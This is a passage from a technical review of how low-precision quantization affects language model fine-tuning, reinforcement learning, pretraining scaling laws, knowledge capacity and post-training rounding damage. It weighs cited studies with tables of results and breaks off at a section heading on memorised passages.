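The differences also amount to only one or two examples. Yasuno held out a fifth of each dataset, which makes 78 balanced examples and 86 imbalanced ones. QLoRA therefore got 67 right against LoRA's 65 on the balanced data, and 78 against 79 on the imbalanced data. If only one of the two models got each of eight balanced examples right, and each model was equally likely to be the correct one, one model would lead by two or more 73% of the time. Yasuno also used these same examples to pick the best of 20 epochs for each model, which makes the comparison depend even more on chance.

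On a separate test set of 116 examples drawn from balanced data, both methods got 101 right. On 100 newly written descriptions, QLoRA got 47 right and the other method got 34. A gap that large is less likely to come from the choice of test items, but three of the ten causes account for all of it, and a second training run could change how a model handles those three.

Changing the random seed can easily move scores by as much as Yasuno's 2.57-point gain. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a small model to write database queries, using QLoRA with NF4, and its three seeds scored 53.2%, 50.8% and 53.6%, a range of 2.8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, without quantization, varied less than the NF4 runs, although the paper suggests that quantization made training more stable.

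### Larger comparisons

Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, compared the two methods on 170,000 commonsense training examples, averaging accuracy over eight tests.

| Model | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.1% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0% | 88.8% |

QLoRA is never ahead in the commonsense comparisons. Most of the gaps are small, and the largest compares a single 16-bit run with the average of three QLoRA runs. On grade-school maths, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.9% with QLoRA and 84.8% with LoRA. These results suggest that 4-bit weights are unlikely to help in general. However, the commonsense models saw each training example only once, so they had little chance to overfit. 4-bit weights may still help when a model trains on a small dataset for many epochs, as in the bridge study.

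Rounding the adapters does restrict what the model can learn during fine-tuning. Park and Lee trained adapters with one bit per weight on a 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B. Training loss levelled off at 1.18, against 1.02 with 16-bit adapters, but perplexity on Wikipedia text was lower, at 9.86 against 10.39. Park and Lee call this a sign of regularisation. However, the training data consisted of instructions and answers, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia was 9.80 before fine-tuning, so an adapter that left the model unchanged would have scored better than both.

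The same happened on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The untuned model scored 54.3, the better one-bit version 52.7 and the 16-bit version 43.3. The one-bit adapters seem mainly to have preserved what the model could already do, and a 16-bit adapter with a lower learning rate might do the same. On LLaMA-2, the one-bit adapters had lower average scores than the 16-bit ones at both model sizes tested.

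### Reinforcement learning and the value of variety

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers. It makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts. GRPO, a common algorithm, scores each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of all attempts at that problem, and dividing by their standard deviation. If every attempt fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them.

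Varied attempts therefore help. If a model tries a correct but unusual approach 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include it. If it does so 3% of the time, about 22% will. Researchers usually measure variety by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

*QeRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, MIT and two other universities, proposes that 4-bit weights provide this variety as a side effect. Quantized models tend to start with higher entropy, which the paper argues helps them find better solutions. The researchers trained adapters on Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

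| Base weights | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 61.2 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 88.1 |
| NF4 | 57.5 | 76.1 | 70.5 | 85.0 |
| MXFP4 | 59.8 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 86.4 |
| NVFP4 | 59.4 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 88.5 |
| NVFP4 with added noise | – | 83.7 | – | 90.8 |
| BF16, training all weights | 61.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

NVFP4 beat 16-bit LoRA by 7.2 points on the smaller model and by 0.4 points, or about five of the 1,319 test problems, on the larger one. NF4 and MXFP4 didn't beat 16-bit LoRA at either size. If rounding error itself caused the benefit, it would be odd for only one of the three 4-bit formats to show it. On the 7B model, the formats that lost the least accuracy from rounding also scored highest at the end.

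The researchers acknowledge that rounding error is static, while good exploration starts broad and narrows later, so they add fresh random noise at each forward pass. After an initial stage without it, the noise starts at a standard deviation of 0.01 and shrinks by about 28% at each further stage. It goes into the normalisation weights, which aren't quantized, so a developer could add it to a 16-bit model just as easily. The tables include no such model, so the extra 2.3 points on the 7B model may have nothing to do with 4-bit weights.

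Results on harder problems were similar. Averaged over four competition-maths tests, plain NVFP4 was 1.3 points ahead of 16-bit LoRA at 7B and 0.3 ahead at 14B, but 0.8 behind at 32B. Nearly all of the 7B lead came from a test with 40 problems, where NVFP4 solved the equivalent of two more. With the added noise, NVFP4 led by 0.7 points at 7B, 1.8 at 14B and 3.4 at 32B.

The 4-bit models also trained at a learning rate of 0.00001, twice that of the 16-bit models, because 16-bit training collapsed at higher rates. When both used the lower rate, the 4-bit model was only marginally ahead. Training stably at a higher learning rate is an advantage, but a different one from exploring better. The higher rate can't fully explain the lead, though, because the NF4 models also used it and did no better than the 16-bit models.

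Other experiments have found parity or a small loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference between NF4 and 16-bit bases on five benchmarks at 32 billion parameters, though it didn't test NVFP4. Xu and colleagues rounded weights to NVFP4 during reinforcement learning of Qwen3-8B and reached an average of 50.8% on five reasoning tests. Training in 16 bits reached 52.1%, which fell to 48.1% when the finished model was rounded. As in the earlier QAT comparisons, training with rounding recovered most of the accuracy lost to rounding but didn't beat the unrounded model. In *BitRL*, Sajid, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) used a frozen ternary model to control simple agents. Its starting entropy was 11% higher than at 16 bits, but it scored lower on eight of nine tasks.

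### Where the rounding enters

Rounding can also reduce entropy, depending on which numbers the software rounds. QeRL rounds the weights that generate the attempts. Suppose a model gives the most likely next token a probability of 98% and an alternative 2%. If rounding shifts the gap between their scores by 1, the alternative's probability becomes either 5.3% or 0.7%. The average of these is 3.0%, so over many such choices the model picks alternatives more often. This increase depends on the model being confident. If two tokens are equally likely, any shift makes one more likely than the other, which lowers the entropy.

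*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026) studied rounding later, after the model has finished its attempts. GRPO and similar algorithms often make several updates from one batch of attempts. To keep the model from changing too much, they divide each token's probability under the updated model by its probability when it was sampled. With typical limits of 0.8 and 1.2, training stops raising a good token's probability once this ratio passes 1.2 and stops lowering a bad token's probability once it falls below 0.8.

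Software computes this ratio by subtracting two log-probabilities and taking the exponential. Common training programs first round both log-probabilities to BF16. The rounding errors average to zero, but the exponential turns an error of +0.02 into a 2.02% increase and an error of −0.02 into only a 1.98% decrease, so the ratio is too high on average.

This affects the two limits in opposite ways. A good token's true ratio of 1.19 can appear as 1.21, so training stops raising its probability sooner than it should. A bad token's true ratio of 0.79 can appear as 0.81, so training keeps lowering its probability after it should have stopped. Unusual tokens that led to correct answers gain less probability than they should, and entropy falls. The rounding adds no variety to compensate, because the model has already generated its attempts.

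Petrenko and colleagues proved that the bias is upward, but it is very small on average. For a token with a log-probability near −5, where BF16 values are about 0.03 apart, the bias averages less than 0.01%. Their measurements are more persuasive. With rounding, tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often than in a full-precision calculation. When they removed this rounding and switched training from BF16 to the more finely spaced FP16, the entropy of a Qwen3-8B agent rose during training instead of collapsing. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

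A third option, used for speed, is to round only the model that generates the attempts and compute the updates in full precision. The updates are then based on slightly different probabilities from those that produced the attempts, and *QaRL* (2026) reports that this mismatch destabilises training. Its method, which uses rounded weights for both steps and controls the updates more tightly, raised maths scores by 5.5 points. *QUADS* (2026) traces most of the instability in 4-bit sampling to rounded activations rather than weights. QeRL avoids both problems because it keeps activations in 16 bits and uses the same 4-bit weights for sampling and updating.

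Even in QeRL's favourable set-up, the effect of a fixed error probably fades. *EfficientRollout* (2026) compared models with their own 4-bit copies throughout reinforcement learning and found that the copies agreed with them more often about the next token as the models became more confident. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that entropy declined during GRPO with standard NVFP4 training, as it did with BF16.

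### Separating exploration from regularisation

Researchers could easily test the exploration claim by changing the sampling temperature. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely without changing any weights. They could train a 16-bit model at whatever temperature gives it the same entropy as the 4-bit model. If the 16-bit model then performs as well, the extra variety explains the gain. They would need to keep adjusting the temperature during training, because *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) shows that sampling at a high temperature itself tends to raise a model's entropy.

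If the 16-bit model didn't catch up, better exploration could still explain the 4-bit model's advantage. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), adding random noise to the weights made Qwen2.5-Math learn faster, although its entropy stayed close to its level under ordinary GRPO. The paper advises against using entropy to measure exploration.

The second control is therefore to add random errors to a 16-bit base, matching the size of the NVFP4 errors in each layer, and freeze them. If this model improves as much as the 4-bit one, only the size of the number format's errors matters. Drawing new errors for each batch would show whether changing noise works better, as there is good reason to expect. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) points out that each random change to the weights creates a slightly different agent, which follows a consistent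 strategy through a whole attempt. Frozen rounding errors create only one such agent.

Every version needs its own learning-rate search and more than a few seeds. In one of Islam's comparisons between two fine-tuning methods, one method led by 0.29 points over three seeds, with a p-value of 0.005. Over six seeds the lead was 0.32 points, but the p-value rose to 0.14, because each method's first three runs had happened to score unusually close to one another.

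Training reward helps distinguish exploration from regularisation. A model that explores better should solve more training problems, whereas a regulariser should improve test accuracy without raising the training reward. On the harder problems in QeRL, the 4-bit 7B model's training reward rose sharply within 200 steps, while 16-bit LoRA needed more than 500. This is consistent with better exploration or a higher learning rate, but not with regularisation.

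## What a network learns when it is trained in low precision

Rounding during pretraining can affect what a model learns, whereas fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a model that already has most of its knowledge. One hypothesis is that a low-precision network learns the same things as a smaller full-precision network, because each low-precision weight holds less information. The alternative is that it learns different things, so that no full-precision network of any size would match it on every skill.

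Losses alone can't decide between them, because almost any low-precision network has the same loss as some smaller full-precision one.

### The effective-parameter formula

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, turned the first hypothesis into a formula. They started from a standard scaling law, which predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

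loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Researchers fit the constants A, B, E, α and β to many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Kumar and colleagues replaced N with an effective number of parameters, which depends on the bit width P of the weights:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

The constant γ sets how quickly extra bits stop helping. The actual fit also has a small offset in the exponent, which makes the effective share of the parameters at P bits 1 − e^(0.304 − P/2.67). That share is 93% at 8 bits, 70% at 4 bits and 56% at 3 bits. A 4-bit network with 220 million parameters should therefore reach the same loss as a full-precision network with 153 million. The predicted increase in loss from the rounding is about 0.06.

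The training runs behind this fit used weights of 3 to 12 bits, plus BF16 for comparison, in models of 30 to 220 million parameters. Kumar and colleagues checked their predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Ternary weights, at 1.58 bits, are below the fitted range, so their effective share of 25% is an extrapolation.

The formula in which low precision reduces a network's effective number of parameters fits well, but so do others. It explained 82% of the variation in loss on held-out runs, compared with 74% for a formula in which low precision reduces the effective amount of training data and 84% for one in which it reduces both. Kumar and colleagues chose the first partly because it is simple and easy to interpret. They measured only loss, so they couldn't test whether a 4-bit network has learned the same things as its smaller full-precision equivalent.

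### What later fits changed

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, fitted a separate effective share for each bit width instead of assuming a curve. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, went back to the curve and fitted it to larger models, with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. Their best results came from a k-means grid, which puts its levels where the weights cluster. These are the effective shares when only the weights are in low precision:

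| Fit | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 70% | 36% (extrapolated) | 7% (extrapolated) |
| Frantar and colleagues | 92% | 70% | 47% |
| Maskey and colleagues, k-means grid | 72% | 49% | 31% |

The fits disagree even at 4 bits, where all three had data. They used different quantizers, architectures and training data, so the effective share must depend on more than the bit width. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects it. With 4-bit weights and activations, *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found that the Shampoo optimizer kept the largest share, followed by the more common AdamW.

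Better training methods have also lowered the practical limit on precision. Kumar and colleagues estimated that pretraining uses computing power best at 7 to 8 bits. *QuEST* (2025) trained networks stably with 1-bit weights and activations and found the best trade-off at around 4 bits. In *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), a single formula predicted the loss at 1, 2, 4 and 6 bits about as well as separate formulas did. Loss at low precision is therefore quite predictable, though predicting it doesn't show what the networks learn.

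A bigger problem for the effective-parameter formula is that it predicts the same gap between low and full precision however long training lasts, because rounding changes only the first term of the scaling law. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, tested this prediction in 268 runs with 4-bit weights, activations or both, using models of 74 to 595 million parameters. With 4-bit weights alone, raising the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens widened the gap by 43% on average. Their formula, which includes the amount of data, cut the typical error in predicting the gap from 19.3% to 5.2%.

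Chen and colleagues' constants imply that a 4-bit network with 595 million parameters performs as well as a full-precision network 91% of its size after training on 10 billion tokens, but only 88% of its size after 100 billion. Frantar and colleagues concluded that this percentage doesn't depend on the amount of data, but they tested this only by doubling the data. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured, doubling would widen the gap with full precision by just 12%, which is easy to miss. The damage from rounding a model after training also grows with the amount of training data.

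### How far the weights move

Liu and colleagues applied quantization-aware training to trained full-precision models and measured how far the weights moved, as a share of their original total magnitude. The weights moved by 10 to 20% at 3 and 4 bits, and by about 40% at 2 bits and below. The 3-bit and 4-bit models came close to full-precision accuracy after about 10 billion tokens. The models with lower bit widths took about 30 billion tokens to level off and never fully reached that accuracy.

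Liu and colleagues hypothesise that QAT works differently on each side of this divide. At 3 and 4 bits, it would compensate for rounding by shifting weights between nearby grid values, which fits the basin account of QAT. At 2 bits and below, it would reconstruct the network, forming new internal representations because the old ones no longer fit on the grid.

The distances are weak evidence for it, because rounding to a coarse grid moves weights further even when nothing is learned. In the hand example at the start, rounding alone changes the four weights by 6% of their total magnitude at 4 bits, and by 45% under the common ternary rule. If the measurement used rounded weights, much of the jump could be rounding error. Measuring latent weights would avoid this problem, but on a coarse grid they have to move further before the rounded weights change.

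The distance the weights move is also a poor measure of how much the network's function changes. In the two-weight product model, going from (4, 0.25) to (1, 1) moves the weights by 88% without changing any prediction. In a large network, a tiny average movement could still remove particular facts.

Liu and colleagues also found that quantization-aware training worked better from a finished model than from scratch at every bit width. So even a 2-bit network reuses something from the original model, but researchers have to test the network's knowledge to find out what.

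### Counting the facts in a network

In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced a way to measure how much information a language model stores. They trained models on biographies of invented people, using a program to pick the details at random. Because they knew how the program made its choices, they could calculate how much information the data contained. They found that full-precision models can store about two bits per parameter.

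Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, used this method to measure the knowledge capacity of networks trained in low precision. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. The capacity in bits per parameter is

R = (n/N) × [max(0, log₂K − p₁/ln 2) + max(0, log₂S − p₂/ln 2)]

where n is the number of people, N the number of parameters, K the number of possible names and S the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses p₁, on the name, and p₂, on all six attributes together, are in natural-log units called nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits.

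Each bracketed term is the information available minus the uncertainty that remains. A birth month, for example, contains log₂12 ≈ 3.58 bits. A model that gives each month equal probability has a loss of 2.48 nats, or 3.58 bits, so it has learned nothing. If its loss falls to 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, it has learned 3.58 − 0.72 = 2.86 bits.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained GPT-2-style models from scratch at five precisions and four sizes, from 2.5 million to 50 million parameters. Only the weights were in low precision, and all the low-bit versions had a 4-bit embedding and output head. The training data was facts about people. The number of people grew with the model, from 75,000 to almost two million, so the data always held 2.25 bits per parameter, slightly more than a model can store. Training repeated each person's facts 1,000 times. The learning rate followed the usual cosine schedule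 down to a tenth of its peak.

| Share of 16-bit capacity kept | 2.5M | 10M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4 bits | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3 bits | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |
| Ternary perplexity, relative to 16-bit | 1.39× | 1.41× | 1.58× | 2.88× |

As the models grew from 2.5 to 25 million parameters, the ternary models' perplexity disadvantage hardly changed, but their capacity relative to the 16-bit models fell by three quarters. At 50 million parameters, the 3-bit model did better than the 4-bit model, but this may be due to chance because the 8-bit, 4-bit and 3-bit results each come from a single run.

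A simple limit on how much a ternary weight can store doesn't explain the decline. Every model had the same number of parameters per person, so such a limit should have reduced capacity by the same proportion at every size.

### Capacity gained and then lost

Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured capacity throughout training and found that the larger ternary models did acquire it. At 25 million parameters, capacity rose for more than half the schedule, peaked and then collapsed. The collapse began when the learning rate had fallen to between 0.0001 and 0.00016, whether the run lasted for 1,000 presentations of the data or 4,000.

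To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the stage of training, they took two models that hadn't collapsed and continued training copies of them at fixed rates. All eight copies trained at rates between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed after 170 to 410 more presentations, while copies trained at 0.0004 or above stayed stable. They also returned three collapsed models to the safe peak rate for 250 presentations, but the models didn't regain their earlier capacity.

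Almost all of the damage was in the birth month. None of the ternary models ever predicted the month better than chance, but during a collapse they became extremely confident in their guesses. The output head has one row of weights for each token, and a longer row can give its token a larger score. In one run, the average length of the twelve month rows grew from 18.5 to 41.7 while the other rows shrank slightly, and the largest month score rose from 431 to 11,879. Correct predictions would have reduced the gradient and stopped this growth.

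Paudel and Sheshappanavar changed the biographies and confirmed that an unlearned value caused the collapse. The collapse disappeared when they removed the month or made it predictable from the person's first name. It also disappeared when the month had 200 possible values instead of 12, and the model partly learned those values. When they replaced the whole birth date with an unrelated label that had 12 possible values, capacity fell to the collapsed level again.

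This kind of failure can also happen without low precision. One of the three 16-bit models with 50 million parameters failed 70% of the way through training. Its loss on people's names rose from 16 to 70 nats. Low precision seems to make an existing instability much more likely to appear.

### How much knowledge the collapse destroyed

The capacity formula overstates the collapse because it adds the losses on all six attributes before it replaces a negative total with zero. Confident wrong predictions of the month can therefore cancel out the credit for facts the model still stores.

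One of the 25-million-parameter models shows how large this effect can be. Its capacity fell from 0.338 to 0.117 bits per parameter while its loss on the month of birth rose from 2.58 to 7.21 nats, an increase of 6.7 bits per person. At 0.041 people per parameter, that increase subtracts 0.27 bits per parameter from the capacity, more than the whole drop. The model's predictions of the day, year and city of birth improved slightly.

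Other ways of measuring capacity give higher estimates for the collapsed models. If each attribute's score is floored at zero separately, ternary models keep 11% of the 16-bit capacity at 50 million parameters, not 6%. Another estimator, which compares the loss on people in the training data with the loss on people the model has never seen, shows hardly any collapse. With it, ternary models keep 19% at 25 million parameters, not 9%. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that they don't know how much of the collapse is lost knowledge.

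### The schedule matters as well as the grid

If time spent at certain learning rates causes the collapse, a schedule that passes through them quickly should prevent it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar kept the rate at its peak for 90% of training and lowered it only in the last 10%. This short cooldown spends about 23 presentations in the dangerous range, compared with about 230 for the cosine schedule. At 25 million parameters, the capacities were:

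| Weights | Cosine schedule | Short cooldown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.720 | 1.644 | −4% |
| 8 bits | 1.593 | 1.684 | +6% |
| 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.229 | +23% |
| 3 bits | 0.551 | 0.898 | +63% |
| Ternary | 0.155 | 0.412 | +166% |

Ternary capacity became 2.7 times as high at 25 million parameters and 4.3 times as high at 50 million. These gains depend on how capacity is measured, and the estimator that compares seen and unseen people gives a gain of only 1.2 times at 25 million parameters. At that size, a cooldown over the last third of training, which earlier work had found best for loss, kept only 15% of the 16-bit capacity, compared with 24% for the short cooldown.

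Cutting the output head's learning rate to a tenth also prevented the collapse under the cosine schedule, as did replacing the clipped straight-through estimator with an unclipped version or with random rounding. What a ternary network keeps therefore depends on the schedule and the update rule as well as the grid. Most comparisons of precisions use one schedule throughout, which may be unfair to the low-precision networks.

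With the short cooldown, ternary models kept 24 to 26% of the 16-bit capacity at 10, 25 and 50 million parameters. The smaller-network hypothesis predicts a constant share, and extending Kumar and colleagues' curve gives 25%. The match with that curve may be a coincidence, because Maskey and colleagues' fit for an evenly spaced grid gives 39% for ternary weights, and Frantar and colleagues' results would put the share roughly between 47 and 70%. A more direct test would train a 16-bit network with a quarter of the parameters on data about the same people, then check whether it learned the same facts.

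### Which abilities ternary models keep

The best evidence against the smaller-network hypothesis comes from *Spectra* (Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues, 2024), which compares ternary and 16-bit language models with 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The largest ternary model, with 3.9 billion parameters, had a validation loss equivalent to that of a 16-bit model with 1.1 billion. However, it matched the 16-bit model with 3.9 billion parameters on benchmarks of commonsense and knowledge, and in how often it favoured stereotypes.

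The ternary model's higher loss came mainly from web text similar to its training data. On two cleaner collections, Penn Treebank and LAMBADA, it did about as well as the 16-bit model or better. Kaushal and colleagues infer that the ternary model is less able to memorise its training data and does worse on similar text, but remains competitive on other kinds. If so, the two kinds of network learn different things.

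The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the 16-bit models used a cosine learning-rate schedule, while the ternary models had their learning rate cut halfway through training and no weight decay in the last third. Kaushal and colleagues removed the weight decay because they considered ternary weights enough of a regulariser. Training loss then fell faster, but that doesn't show that ternary weights regularise enough. Given how much the schedule mattered in the biography experiments, it may account for some of the differences here.

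Kaushal and colleagues also claim that ternary models have a similar knowledge capacity to 16-bit ones. This seems to contradict the biography results, but the two experiments measure different things. Benchmarks such as SciQ and TriviaQA mostly ask about well-known facts, which a model can know without being near its storage limit. Paudel and Sheshappanavar gave their models more facts than they could store. When they gave a 50-million-parameter ternary model only 371,000 people to learn about, it stored 78% as much as the 16-bit model, because the 16-bit model had nearly run out of facts to learn. Ternary weights may therefore have little effect on a model's common knowledge but greatly reduce how many rare details it can store.

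Converting a finished model produces a more uneven result. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) applied ternary QAT to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B. They report that the converted model kept 77.1% of the original's performance, averaged over ten benchmarks. They chose benchmarks on which the converted model clearly beat guessing, so the average leaves out its worst failures.

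The percentage also counts points that a model can get without any ability. On the ten benchmarks, the converted model averaged 42.8% and the original 56.7%, while the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer averaged 31.2%. The converted model kept less than half of the original's lead over that baseline.

Specialist knowledge declined most. Malik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the answers to MMLU, a broad exam-style test, from each model's internal activations. The classifier got 43.8% right with the original model and 26.2% with the ternary model, compared with 25% for guessing. The knowledge was therefore either missing from the ternary model or in a form that a simple classifier could not find. When asked for the letter of the correct answer, the ternary model chose A on 98.6% of the questions. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was 12.1 times as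 high as the original's.

Fine-tuning the ternary network on a sentiment test raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 89.8%, which is 95.6% of the accuracy the original reached with the same fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that the network kept useful internal structure. But sentiment is a fairly easy task, and they didn't fine-tune an untrained ternary network for comparison, so it is unclear how much the pretraining helped.

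Malik and colleagues converted their model to ternary weights with only 72.4 million tokens of quantization-aware training. Liu and colleagues found that ternary models keep improving up to about 30 billion tokens, roughly 400 times as many. Malik and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of ternary weights from that of the short retraining, so their results describe a model that had only partly recovered from the conversion.

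The biography experiments suggest that longer retraining wouldn't recover everything. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar converted a 16-bit model to ternary weights, about 90% of its stored knowledge disappeared within 25 presentations of the data. The model then relearned the facts, but only to the level of a ternary model trained from scratch. This looks like the reconstruction that Liu and colleagues proposed. Starting from a finished model may give ternary training a head start on general language ability but not on facts about individuals.

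### Above one billion parameters

Most of what researchers know about larger models concerns loss and benchmark scores. Maskey and colleagues found that the effective-parameter formula still fits the loss reasonably well at 3.9 billion parameters, explaining about 96% of the variation. They also trained three models whose weights use roughly the same memory: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model did best on tasks that require written answers.

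The formula predicts this order, giving the three models roughly 4, 8.7 and 9.7 billion effective parameters with the k-means shares. The result is useful to anyone with a fixed amount of memory, but the 1-bit model had almost eight times as many parameters as the 16-bit one. The experiment didn't include a 16-bit model with about 10 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the 1-bit model learned the same things as its supposed equivalent.

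The 3.9-billion-parameter models of Kaushal and colleagues are still the clearest comparison at equal parameter counts. Liu and colleagues converted an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model to ternary weights and closed 38% of the accuracy gap between an earlier ternary version and the full-precision model.

The capacity measurements stop at 50 million parameters and cover only invented biographies. Paudel and Sheshappanavar haven't tested whether ordinary text also contains values that a model sees constantly but never learns, like the birth month in their data. If it does, a large ternary model could become badly overconfident about those values late in training, and its average loss might barely show it.

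## What rounding after training removes first

Rounding a trained model's weights can remove part of what the model learned. How much it removes depends on how the model was trained as well as on the number of bits.

### Damage and training data

In 2024, two groups fitted formulas for the damage from PTQ, meaning the loss after rounding minus the loss before. Kumar and colleagues used GPTQ to round their BF16 models of 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. Their formula is

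damage = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D and N are again the numbers of training tokens and parameters, but P is now the bit width after rounding. C, a, b and c are positive constants. The fitted values of a and b were similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter.

As training data grows, the unrounded model's test loss falls more and more slowly, but the damage from rounding keeps rising. Past some point, more pretraining therefore makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues saw this in models trained on very many tokens per parameter.

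Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied larger models. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, or copies saved during training. They took 20 checkpoints at each of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion tokens, and rounded them to 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their fit was

damage = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

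For a model with one billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, this gives damage of about 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.22 at 3 bits. Doubling the data raises the damage by 44%, while doubling the parameters lowers it by about 15%.

If a model and its training dataset both become ten times as large, the damage from rounding stays roughly the same under the formula of Kumar and colleagues but doubles under that of Ouyang and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues extended their formula to 100 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times the largest dataset used to fit it, and predicted severe damage at 2 and 3 bits.

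### Learning-rate decay

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both groups attributed too much of the damage to the data. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. One of these models, the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens before the rate was lowered. The damage from rounding rose early in training, stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens, and then rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

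Public training runs can't isolate the cause, because developers often change several things at once. OLMo 2's developers, for example, also switched to higher-quality data when they lowered the learning rate steeply at the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a 160-million-parameter model on a single dataset. They held the learning rate constant for up to 100 billion tokens and started separate decays at several points along the way. After the decay, the damage from rounding was similar whether the model had trained on about 10 billion tokens or 100 billion.

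They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. With the original cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage again grew with the amount of data. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, the damage didn't grow in the larger model and grew more slowly in the smaller one. The schedule explains much of the growth, but the amount of data may also have a separate effect, at least in very small models.

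| Comparison | Most training tokens | Can it separate data from learning rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, complete cosine runs of different lengths | 26 billion | No, because longer runs also lower the rate more slowly |
| Ouyang and colleagues, checkpoints from the middle of runs | 206 billion | No, because later checkpoints also have lower rates |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, public checkpoints | 15 trillion | Partly, because some runs have a long constant phase |
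| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, their own runs | 100 billion | Yes, but only for very small models |

Rounding may do less damage when the loss is flatter around the trained weights. In the 160-million-parameter model, the total curvature of the loss stayed fairly level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, much like the damage from rounding. Along one direction, a rounding error adds half the curvature times the squared error to the loss. An error of 0.02 therefore adds 0.02 when the curvature is 100, but an error of 0.01 adds 0.05 when the curvature is 1,000. Consistent with this explanation, rounding moved the weights further but raised the loss less in runs with a higher peak learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present the link between curvature and damage as a hypothesis, and raw curvature also depends on the scale of the weights.

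Developers can use some of these results without knowing the cause. Peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave the small model about the same full-precision loss, but rounding did less damage after training at the higher rate. A test on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints also helped. In a run with a constant learning rate, the averaged model was worse at full precision than models trained with a decaying learning rate, but it matched or beat them at 3 bits.

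Later training stages also change how much rounding harms a model. In SmolLM3, extra training on reasoning increased the harm, while supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it. The released model is a weighted average of two checkpoints, and 3-bit rounding harmed it less than it harmed either checkpoint. The number of training tokens therefore doesn't reliably predict how much rounding will harm a particular released model.

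### Losses that an average hides

Average loss can rise only slightly even when a network gets much worse on particular kinds of input. If a test covers 100 equally common classes and accuracy falls by 20 points on two of them but stays the same on the rest, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues compared image classifiers before and after quantization and pruning, which deletes weights. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on some classes fell much more than average. The images whose predicted class changed were often unusual, wrongly labelled or hard for people to classify. Quantization harmed fewer classes than pruning did. The networks were convolutional and rounded to 8 or 16 bits, so the results don't show how much a 4-bit language model loses, but they explain why researchers began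 to look beyond average accuracy.

Text that a language model has memorised word for word is one of the easiest kinds of rare content to check, because there is only one right answer.

### Memorised passages

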